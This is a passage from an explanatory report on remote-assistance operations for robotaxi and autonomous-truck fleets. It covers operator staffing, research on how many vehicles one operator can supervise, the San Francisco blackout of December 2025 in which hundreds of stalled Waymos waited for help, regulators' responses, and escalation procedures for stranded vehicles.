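To bring the illustrative fleet back to its normal load during the surge, the company could either cut it from 1,000 active vehicles to about 333 or keep them all running with about 55 operators. Moving sessions to another centre does not reduce the total work, but it helps when that centre has idle staff or when a fire drill or computer failure affects one site.

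All of them take time. A robotaxi with a passenger has to finish its trip before it can leave service, and one that is already stuck still needs an operator. Extra operators must already be trained and able to log in quickly. Motional's training programme takes about 60 days, so a company cannot meet a surge by hiring. In the table of waits, the average wait grows fivefold between 83% and 93% utilisation, which suggests acting early. Zoox did not say at what level it acts.

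If one of Waymo's four centres has an outage, software reassigns its work to another centre, and the company can put more agents on duty. A surge in requests from the vehicles would still require spare agents somewhere in the network.

### Fan-out: a limit set by attention

So far the handling time has been a fixed 60 seconds. In practice it depends on the person, the screen and the number of different problems that person has just dealt with. Researchers who study teams of robots have worked on this since the early 2000s. They call the number of robots one person can operate at once "fan-out".

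Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built the measure from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction effort is, roughly, how long a person has to spend on it before they can leave it alone again. The fan-out is:

(interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

A vehicle that drives for 60 minutes between requests and needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 61. This is close to the ceiling of 60 in the pooling table because both figures describe an operator who is never idle. Fan-out doesn't account for how long vehicles wait for help. A lone operator who had to keep the average wait to about 6 seconds could cover only about five such vehicles.

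Olsen and Goodrich warned that the two quantities are not independent. A robot that can run for hours may need such elaborate instructions that the operator gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, although it then gets less done. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, likewise treated the time a person has free for other robots as depending on both the robot's autonomy and the interface design.

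Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Eight people competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. The simple robots stopped at any obstacle, the "bounce" robots could get round small ones, and the "plan" robots could see a short distance and choose a route. All three types had the same controls. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

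| Robot type | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounce | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plan | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

One person could keep more than three times as many robots moving when the robots were smarter. Removing some of the obstacles nearly doubled the number again for the robots that could plan. The smaller display forced people to scroll around the maze, which reduced the number for every type of robot. A remote assistance company could therefore raise its ratio of vehicles to operators through better software, easier roads or better screens, and nobody could tell which from the ratio alone.

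The maze favours a higher number of robots per operator than a city would, because the simulated robots never crashed and a stationary robot did no harm. Even in the best case, about half of the 18 robots were standing still on average. That much idleness would be unacceptable in a robotaxi fleet, because a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane delays other people and may block an ambulance.

Later researchers found that the simple formulas overestimate how many vehicles one operator can handle. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell extended the earlier model for people who supervise several drones. They added the time vehicles spend waiting and used experimental evidence to show that this can greatly change the predicted maximum. A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed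 that it needs attention.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. An operator who doubts a robot checks on it early and has less time for the others. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

This problem of trust mostly concerns operators who watch vehicles. When agents work through a queue, the requests come from the vehicles, so an agent's doubts don't add interruptions. They could still make each request take longer if the agent keeps watching to check that the car gets through.

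### The time it takes to understand a scene

Olsen and Wood divided the time an operator spends on one robot into four parts: noticing which robot needs attention, recalling or working out its situation, deciding what it should do, and entering the command. They found that entering the command was a minor part of this time when people had several robots.

With request queues, software picks the next vehicle, so operators largely don't have to. But queues make it harder for operators to understand the vehicle's situation. The operator of a small group of drones may remember where each one was going, while an operator in a large pool starts without that context.

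A small change in handling time has a large effect on staffing. If operators in the illustrative fleet take 15 seconds longer than planned to understand each scene, the handling time rises to 75 seconds and the offered load to 20.8, so 20 operators can no longer keep up. The company would need 25 operators, or one for every 40 vehicles, to keep the average wait to about 5 seconds. Measuring handling time with tired staff, at night and in unfamiliar places is therefore as important as measuring the request rate.

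Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long its staff take to connect and to resolve a request. These times would improve a staffing estimate. Judging staff by speed could encourage hurried answers, which is presumably one reason Waymo also measures correctness.

Experiments with drones suggest that the number of vehicles one operator can supervise depends on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concluded that one experienced operator could efficiently monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones, given particular warning displays and levels of automation. Because health monitoring is only part of the work, the researchers studied control of the mission and onboard equipment separately, with ten highly experienced operators. The figure of 15 therefore cannot be used as the limit for operators who also have to solve each drone's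 problems.

For road vehicles, some researchers recommend splitting these jobs between people. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the argument that one person cannot support a vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, because each job requires building a mental picture of the situation. In its framework, a fleet manager oversees the fleet and passes individual problems to a remote operator, who works on one vehicle at a time. Fleet managers therefore do not count as free operators in the queueing formula.

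*Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to guide automated vehicles through roadworks, quotes a question from Hashimoto and colleagues about small automated carts. If one operator watches several carts and has to take over one of them, how many additional operators do the others need? In the worst case, each remaining cart needs its own operator. The interface in *Introducing ROADS* partly addresses this problem with a second display that shows the front camera of another vehicle while the operator works on the first. The operator can monitor both vehicles but has to divide attention between them.

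Stress can slow operators down when they are most needed. Hampshire and colleagues expect remote operation to be about as demanding as air traffic control, and they cite research in which people under stress remembered less, reacted more slowly and considered fewer alternatives. If requests take longer to handle during a surge, the 20 operators in the earlier example could not answer 1,200 an hour. At 90 seconds per request, they could answer only 800.

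### Boredom

Too little work also causes problems. Chu (*Driving drones can be a drag*, 2012) reported that military drone operators spend most of a shift watching and waiting while automated systems keep the aircraft running.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who is now a robotics professor at George Mason University, studied military drone crews as a doctoral student by sitting beside them in their trailers. She sees robotaxi companies repeating many of the military's early mistakes, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026). She argues that people who monitor vehicles grow bored and less alert when things are quiet, and can be overwhelmed in an emergency. She also blames confusing controls for many drone crashes. In one case, operators shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile.

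Her comparison fits some remote jobs better than others. An agent who answers 50 requests an hour has little chance to get bored. But as driving software improves and requests become rarer, the quiet periods will lengthen. With Goodall's inputs, the two operators for 1,000 vehicles would be busy about 10% of the time, but they would still have to respond within seconds when a request came in. Staffing would then depend on how many alert people were needed on a bad day, and the average load would be a poor guide to that number.

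*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Crandall and Cummings, proposes measures for deciding how many robots a person should supervise. For a vehicle fleet, useful measures would include the time to first response, the share of wrong answers and how both change with utilisation. The letters to Markey describe how the companies audit and coach their staff, but contain none of these measurements.

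### From one seat to a headcount

The queueing formula gives the number of operators needed at their desks. The number a company must employ also depends on its shifts and breaks, which affect how many people it takes to keep one desk staffed for all 168 hours of the week.

| Company | Disclosed pattern | Hours per person per week | People per round-the-clock seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour shifts, 3.5 a week on average | 42, before breaks | 4.0 |
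| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work per shift | 37.5, assuming five shifts | 4.5 |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work per shift | 34.6, assuming five shifts | 4.9 |

May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus a 30-minute lunch, for a total of 80 minutes per shift. The shifts it has disclosed are all in the daytime, so the last column shows what the same pattern would require over 24 hours. Interiano wrote that Aurora's specialists must leave their workstations during breaks but did not say how long the breaks last. If breaks took up 90 minutes of each shift, Aurora would need 4.6 people per seat.

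Waymo's typical shifts run from 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am, so each overlaps the next by an hour. The overlap gives operators time for a handover, but it means that 24 hours of cover takes 27 paid hours.

Long shifts need fewer handovers, but operators may be less alert towards the end. Aurora runs a fatigue programme with special time off and protects staff who report being tired. May Mobility's operators fill in a questionnaire on rest and sobriety before each shift, and managers check them too. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. The letters give no error rates by hour of shift, so they don't show whether an operator in the twelfth hour performs as well as one in the second.

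Under May Mobility's pattern, the illustrative fleet would need about 97 people to fill its 20 seats. If holidays, illness and retraining took up another 12% of working time, it would need about 110. The company would then have 50 active vehicles per operator on duty and about nine per operator on the payroll. It could employ fewer operators if it closed some seats at night, when fewer vehicles are on the road, provided the remaining operators could still handle a sudden cluster of requests.

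## What happened when hundreds of vehicles needed help at once?

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes while they waited for remote assistance. Fortune reported that Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

The event is unusually well documented because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, asked about it. On January 30, Waymo (2026) sent the CPUC an account of the day. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the emergency management, fire and police departments. Waymo was arguing against new rules and the city for them, so each had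 a reason to choose figures that supported its case.

### How the day unfolded

Text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, show part of what happened that evening. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and its story appears in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
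| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's first-responder line | SFMTA |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level | Waymo |
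| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car that has stopped an ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | Lurie texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of robotaxi problems to the city reach their peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana texts Lurie that all the locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But a Waymo was in the way of fire crews at 2:20 pm, and dispatchers were calling the company from about 3 pm. Both accounts can be true if the early cases were few or had other causes. Either way, the first warning signs came well before 5 pm.

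The most serious delays came in the hour before the suspension. An ambulance on its way to an address near Natoma and 7th Streets came upon a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:28 pm, city staff had asked Waymo to move the car, and at 5:55 pm they were still asking when its field team would arrive. Another Waymo, on Grant Avenue, blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. At 5:32 pm, the city had messaged robotaxi companies to avoid that area. At 5:53 pm, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

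Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Ending bookings doesn't clear cars that have already stalled, and cars returning to a depot may have had to cross more junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo says it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

### Why one power cut produced so many requests

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But they sometimes send a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days after the blackout. The car waits at the junction until an agent answers. Agents usually answer quickly, but on December 20 they fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

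The simple queueing model assumes that vehicles ask for help independently of one another. During the blackout, hundreds of cars met the same problem within a few hours. Each car met it repeatedly, and an agent's answer at one junction did not help the car at the next. Waymo had 829 vehicles in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and it says its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, an average of more than eight per car.

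Stopped cars also held up other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed to images of robotaxis blocking one another. He argued that clearing such a jam could mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. For example, if three cars are waiting in line and an agent answers the third one first, that car still cannot move. Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than a shortage of operators would by itself.

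About a quarter of the incidents in the city's records involved more than one robotaxi. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

### What Waymo and the city counted

Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events in the outage area between noon and 11 pm. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

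Some reports gave the number of stoppages as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) referred to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 had stalled. Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area, so the stoppages averaged about two per vehicle, although some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly described nearly 1,600 stoppages.

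Waymo argues that even the correct number overstates its cars' effect on traffic. The total includes cars that stopped because of congestion, other people's driving or a stationary vehicle ahead. The company also says that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain whether the car needed help.

More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself, but that percentage doesn't measure how long the cars stood still. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away would count toward the 96%. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours, and the real total could be much higher.

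Waymo's claim that its cars "successfully" crossed 7,000 dark signals has a similar limitation, because it could include cars that first waited several minutes for an answer. The claim is good evidence that the cars could cross dark signals, but weaker evidence that they did so without holding anyone up.

The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It merged repeat reports and excluded complaints that gave no location. In seven of the incidents, Waymos blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's public transport service, delaying one by 41 minutes.

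The city believes this count is too low because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. The count is far below Waymo's total partly because Waymo's fleet data includes two-minute stops, while the city learns of a stopped car only when someone reports it.

Stalled cars also took up emergency dispatchers' time. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 centre received about 40% more calls than on an average day, the large majority of them unrelated to robotaxis.

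The phone line had failed before. On June 8, 2025, when the city had also activated its emergency centre, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. This suggests the line was unreliable even without a citywide power cut. California now has a 30-second standard for reaching a person on such lines.

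### Cars that people had to move

Waymo said that staff retrieved the cars in the remaining stoppages, just under 4% of the total. Later accounts give slightly different numbers.

| Account | Cars moved by hand | Moved by first responders |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's filing | Under 4% of stoppages, or at most 63 | Two |
| SFMTA | As many as 64, worked out from Waymo's percentage | At least four |
| Waymo's spokesperson, in KQED | 62 by roadside staff or tow trucks | Two more |
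| SFCTA | At least 63 | At least two of these |
| City officials, in Wang | More than 60 | Not given |

The overall totals are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because several of them depend on Waymo's data. The totals also include cars that had parked out of the way of traffic, so people probably had to remove fewer cars than that from traffic lanes.

The disagreement over first responders matters more, because the city's main complaint is that firefighters and police end up doing Waymo's roadside work. Waymo knew of two such cases, while city staff documented at least four. The city's count ends an hour later that night, and Waymo may not have learned of every case.

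### What caused the delays

Waymo accepts that its cars sent requests for help too readily for a fleet of this size. It introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and says they worked well in smaller outages. But a cautious rule that produces a handful of requests when 20 cars are in an outage area can produce hundreds when there are 829.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. His view is compatible with Waymo's account. The cars requested confirmation as Waymo had designed them to, but its operators could not handle the number of requests during a large outage.

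Waymo has not disclosed how many operators were on duty that evening or how many requests they received, so it is harder to tell whether it had too few. If all 7,000 crossings took place between 3 pm and 6 pm, and each required a minute of an agent's time, they would have kept about 39 agents busy. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time in February 2026, so confirmations alone should not have overwhelmed a similar number in December.

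But those agents also served Waymo's other cities, and only some may have been certified to answer this type of question. Many requests could also have arrived within a few minutes, or taken longer to answer because agents had to make sense of a jammed junction. The calculation doesn't rule out a shortage, but it suggests that how Waymo assigned its agents may have mattered as much as how many it had.

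Critics drew different lessons about staffing. Cummings wants the federal government to require companies to provide backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted that any company could keep enough operators for emergencies that come without warning (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). If Gruberg is right, extra staff alone will not be enough, and companies will need to reduce the number of requests for help.

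At a San Francisco Board of Supervisors committee hearing on March 2, 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked why the city should rely on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, replied that the operators' location "had no implications" for the outage, KQED reported. He is probably right about network delay, which is a fraction of a second even to Waymo's centres abroad. Local knowledge might still help an operator understand a blacked-out street, but Waymo released no data on whether it does.

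Smith suggested, explicitly as speculation, that the power cut had also taken down the mobile networks. Waymo said its agents fell behind on requests, which makes a complete network failure unlikely because those requests must have reached them. Coverage may still have been poor on some streets, and Waymo has not published its connection records.

Smith also speculated that the cars had rejected everything their operators suggested. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the city's fire department, told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car. He was describing the department's general experience, so his remark doesn't show how often this happened on December 20.

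Koopman said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having problems. By its own account, Waymo waited 55 minutes after requests surged. The suspension came more than three and a half hours after firefighters had to move a car near the substation. Waymo had reason to suspect a large outage by about 3 pm, when its own facilities lost power.

An earlier suspension would have taken rides away from some people who were relying on them because their trains had stopped, and cars returning to depots would still have met dark signals. But fewer cars would have been on the streets when the surge began at 5 pm, and more of them could have parked before traffic jammed.

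The available evidence fits Koopman's charge better than an explanation based on a single technical fault. Waymo had a cautious rule that led cars to request help, a limited number of people to answer those requests and no procedure that took cars off the road in time. Outsiders would need to know how many requests came in per minute and how long each car waited before they could say how much each of these contributed.

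### What Waymo changed

At the March hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company took full responsibility for the evening's "communication gaps". The city wanted a broader admission. A month earlier, Waymo had told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking to address.

The most important change is meant to prevent the requests. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout and send that information to its fleet. Cars that meet a dark traffic signal there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said, according to Wang. One decision in the operations centre can therefore replace hundreds of separate answers, which should work better than calling in extra staff to answer the requests one by one.

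The change also removes a human check from many crossings. Waymo introduced the check because a car might proceed when it shouldn't, and it has published no safety results for cars that cross dark junctions using the new blackout information. The change depends on Waymo recognising the outage early and on that information reaching the cars.

Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, to recognise outages sooner. Based on Waymo's timeline, such an alert would have gone off at around 5 pm on December 20. It could have cut much of the 55-minute delay before the suspension, but it would not have detected the earlier problems near the substation.

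Waymo has disclosed much less about staffing. Cooper said the company had improved its ability to staff significant incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Jain said that Waymo analyses demand and can add operators to match. He did not explain why this had not prevented the backlog in December, or say whether the ability was new.

Waymo also revised its procedures for power cuts, gave its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first, according to SFCTA. That system could address the problem Smith described if it lets operators free the car at the front of a jam before those behind it. Waymo has not explained how the system sets priorities.

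The city's emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. Waymo's representatives also declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when the company would have more capacity to respond. Supervisor Myrna Melgar concluded that Waymo's support operation was adequate for ordinary days but not for disasters.

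Most of the evidence that the changes work comes from Waymo's own statements. The company could test whether marking a blackout region reduces requests for help by replaying the records from December 20 with the affected region marked and publishing how many requests remained. It could also run a drill with the city to test whether staff answer the phone. The city has asked regulators to require both tabletop and on-road exercises.

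### Later disruptions

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio after a fireworks display. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the dead cars blocked traffic for hours.

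As in the blackout, a single cause affected many cars at once in the July jam, but telling the fleet about a power cut would not have helped, and a remote operator cannot recharge a battery. The jam was also easier to anticipate than the blackout, since the date and place of a fireworks display are known in advance.

Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on November 18, 2026. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet, then paused service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one Waymo blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in San Francisco. Two reported cars is a far better result than in December, which suggests that removing cars early helps. But a company can't do this before a substation fire or an earthquake, because neither comes with a forecast.

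City agencies continued to record smaller problems. GSMinfo, citing Fast Company, reports that San Francisco's emergency department logs dozens of robotaxi incidents a month and that the city now uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events. The fleet was growing, so the number of incidents doesn't show whether each car was causing more or less trouble.

### What the regulator did with the stoppage data

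The CPUC was already reviewing its robotaxi rules in proceeding R.25-08-013 when the blackout happened. On January 9, 2026, Judge Robert Mason asked Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, whether even the number of stopped vehicles was confidential. Stoddard said it was, because competitors could combine it with a map of traffic signals that had lost power to work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. Some of the audience laughed, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

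Three weeks later, Waymo released the total voluntarily but reserved the right to keep other stoppage data secret. The release weakens the claim that the total was a trade secret. The claim is more plausible for detailed records of where its cars stop every day, although a regulator could share those with the city under a confidentiality agreement.

Mason also asked how other companies' vehicles had coped, but the answers gave little basis for comparison. Tesla said the power cut had not affected its cars, which had human drivers at the wheel. Zoox asked for more time and offered to reply in writing.

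The city asked the CPUC to reject confidentiality claims over stoppages on public roads. It wants the number, location and duration of stops so it can plan for disasters, and it wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets. Waymo opposed uniform requirements, arguing that each company should design its own plans and that the operator should decide how to run its fleet during an emergency. Its comments appear in *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), part of a case brought against the company by SEIU, a service workers' union.

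Waymo's argument is somewhat persuasive, because a plan that suits 800 taxis may not suit 20 shuttles. The city's proposal allows for this by tying the requirements to fleet size. The city also has reason to want a say in when a fleet stops, since Waymo kept its service running during the blackout for almost an hour after requests surged.

The CPUC published a proposed ruling, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), on September 4 and could vote on it as early as October 8. It has sections on permit exemptions, reinstating suspended permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but none on stoppages or disaster plans. The proposal would leave the proceeding open, and a separate decision on children who travel alone is to follow.

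## What happens when the remote operator cannot resolve the situation?

When an operator's answer doesn't get a vehicle moving, someone with more authority, more skill or physical access has to take over. No company has published its full escalation procedure, so the table shows a typical path assembled from the companies' letters to Markey and SFMTA's filing on the San Francisco blackout. Where these documents give no trigger for the next step, the last column lists the one their descriptions imply.

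| Step | Who acts | What they can do | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | The ADS | Keep driving, wait or stop safely | It still cannot proceed, or more context would help |
| 2. First answer | An operator from the general pool | Give information, approve a plan or suggest a path | The advice fails, the connection is poor or the task needs a higher certificate |
| 3. Senior help | A supervisor or specialist team | Support the operator or take over the case | The vehicle cannot act on any advice |
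| 4. Remote movement | A Tesla operator or Waymo's Event Response Team | Move the vehicle slowly over a short distance | The tool is unavailable or doesn't work |
| 5. Recovery | A field crew or tow truck | Drive or tow the vehicle away | The vehicle is blocking an emergency and the crew is too far away |
| 6. Emergency services | Police or firefighters | Move the vehicle once the company releases control | None, because this is the last step |

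Few cases go through all six steps. Waymo sends collisions to its senior team. Five of the seven companies rule out remote driving, so their operators can only give advice, and if that fails, someone has to travel to the vehicle.

### When advice fails or nobody answers

The ADS makes the first attempt and can block most later ones by rejecting the agent's suggestions, which leaves the vehicle stuck while the agent thinks of another. None of the letters gives a number of rejected suggestions, or a length of time, after which the agent must pass the case on. Without such a limit, an agent who expects the next suggestion to work could leave a car standing in a traffic lane for several minutes.

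If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck should leave the freeway or make another safe manoeuvre. Interiano gave no test results for this requirement and didn't say how long the truck waits first. At 65 mph a truck covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds, so a long wait could leave too little road to find a safe place to stop.

Motional's cars stop before they request help, so they stay where they are if nobody answers. That is fine in a parking bay but much worse in a traffic lane. The vehicle's fallback can keep it safe, but someone still has to get it moving, so the operations centre needs an alarm for requests that have waited too long.

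### Who takes over from the first operator

Waymo uses software as well as instructions to limit what each agent can do. An agent's account gives access only to the features the agent is certified for, and agents have no access to the system that enforces this. An agent who can confirm that a lane is closed may therefore be unable to suggest a path around the closure, even when the path looks obvious.

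The most complex cases go to the Event Response Team, whose members also gather photographs, police reports and sensor records for regulators. The whole team works in the United States, so a collision case that first reaches an agent in the Philippines has to be transferred there. For less serious problems, supervisors give agents in the Philippines real-time support.

Motional has a shorter escalation chain. Its agents all work in one centre in Las Vegas, and supervisors on site take escalated cases. A supervisor can walk over and look at the agent's screen, but an evacuation of the centre would affect both agents and supervisors. The agents also cannot see or hear inside the cabin, so they would have to hand a passenger's medical emergency to someone who can.

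Tesla described team leads who audit past cases and coach operators, but did not describe leads taking over live cases. Its operators instead have a wider set of commands from the start. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination.

Every change of operator adds delay. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, writes that ten seconds may be enough for a ready driver to take over on an empty highway. He suggests 45 seconds or a minute when the situation is already dangerous, and possibly longer for someone watching remotely. He is discussing people who take over driving, but a senior agent who takes over a case at a jammed junction has to understand much the same scene. A case that passes through three people could be delayed by two or three minutes this way, unless each one hands over a clear account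 of what has already failed.

After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had been travelling at 17 mph before it braked and hit the student. According to the agency, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The student reported minor injuries.

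Waymo told Markey that its automated driving system is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without an operator's confirmation. In Santa Monica, the car first stopped in the lane, then reached the kerb with an agent's help. Both accounts can be true if the car is meant to stay still until someone has checked that the injured person is clear of it, which would be safer than pulling over immediately.

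### Moving the vehicle from a distance

If advice doesn't work, Tesla lets its operators drive the car directly as the "final escalation maneuver". The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla also describes starting from a standstill as a requirement. The system checks the car's condition before it accepts any command, and the automated driving system has to grant access. Tesla says the purpose is to avoid waiting for a field representative or a first responder when a car has stopped in a bad place.

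The low speed limits the damage from delay. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so an operator could still stop it within a short distance even if the combined delay in their view and commands were that long. Tesla did not disclose its actual latency.

Waymo has a narrower tool, for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it has left the lane. Covering 20 metres would take about 22 seconds, compared with less than 5 seconds at Tesla's maximum.

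It is unclear whether using this tool would count as remote driving. Waymo describes the agent as prompting the car, but a person would decide when the car moves and would rely little on the ADS to choose a path. That is closer to driving than answering a question about cones. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo suspended its freeway service nationwide in November 2026, so it now has less use for the tool.

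Neither tool works for every stranded car. Tesla's ADS has to grant a remote driver access, so a car whose driving computer has failed completely may be unable to accept one. A reboot may fix some of these failures. A flat battery, a damaged wheel or a lost connection needs someone at the car.

### Sending someone to the vehicle

If Motional cannot resolve a problem remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send nearby field staff. Waymo's Event Response Team coordinates towing. Tesla also has field representatives who can recover a car by hand. The letters don't state how quickly crews arrive or how many there are, although both affect how long a street stays blocked.

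Cummings, the robotics professor, estimates that hold-ups involving a Waymo take about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo's summary of the Fast Company investigation. If 60 cars each needed a crew for that long, ten crews would take two hours to clear them. A remote agent can answer dozens of requests in an hour, but a crew has to travel to each car, often through the traffic jam the car helped cause.

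The company may also call the police about something happening inside the car. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reported that Waymo disabled a taxi and alerted police while two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. For cases like this, the company needs someone with the authority to end a trip and a clear rule for when to do so, because a wrong decision could leave passengers stopped somewhere unsafe or bring armed officers to a harmless prank.

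### When police or firefighters need the company

Escalation can also start in the street, when a fire crew finds a driverless car in its way. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals. If the car doesn't respond, they try to reach the company through the car's exterior speaker or microphone. If the company's representative cannot move the car remotely, the company may release control so the firefighters can move it themselves. Emergency dispatchers can call the company's hotline in the meantime.

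Hand signals work only if the car recognises and remembers them. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped for an officer directing traffic, then lost sight of the officer when other vehicles passed between them. It moved forward and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* attributes this account to Waymo's recall filing, which covers 4,488 vehicles. The company reportedly finished updating its software in November.

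The car may also not request help because it detects no problem. On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on a Bay Area freeway to clear debris when a Waymo tried to get past them. They blocked it with their patrol cars. The agency said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. An officer on foot would have found it much harder to stop the car.

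The speaker and the hotline both work only if someone answers, and dispatchers who called Waymo's hotline during the blackout waited on hold. If the same staff answer both, a surge in calls can block both. According to GSMinfo, police officers have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support. This helps, but officers who don't know about it lose time.

Manual override takes a firefighter or officer away from the emergency, and if the company has to release control first, the override can fail for the same reason as the hotline. A control that worked without the company's consent would avoid that problem but would need protection against thieves and vandals.

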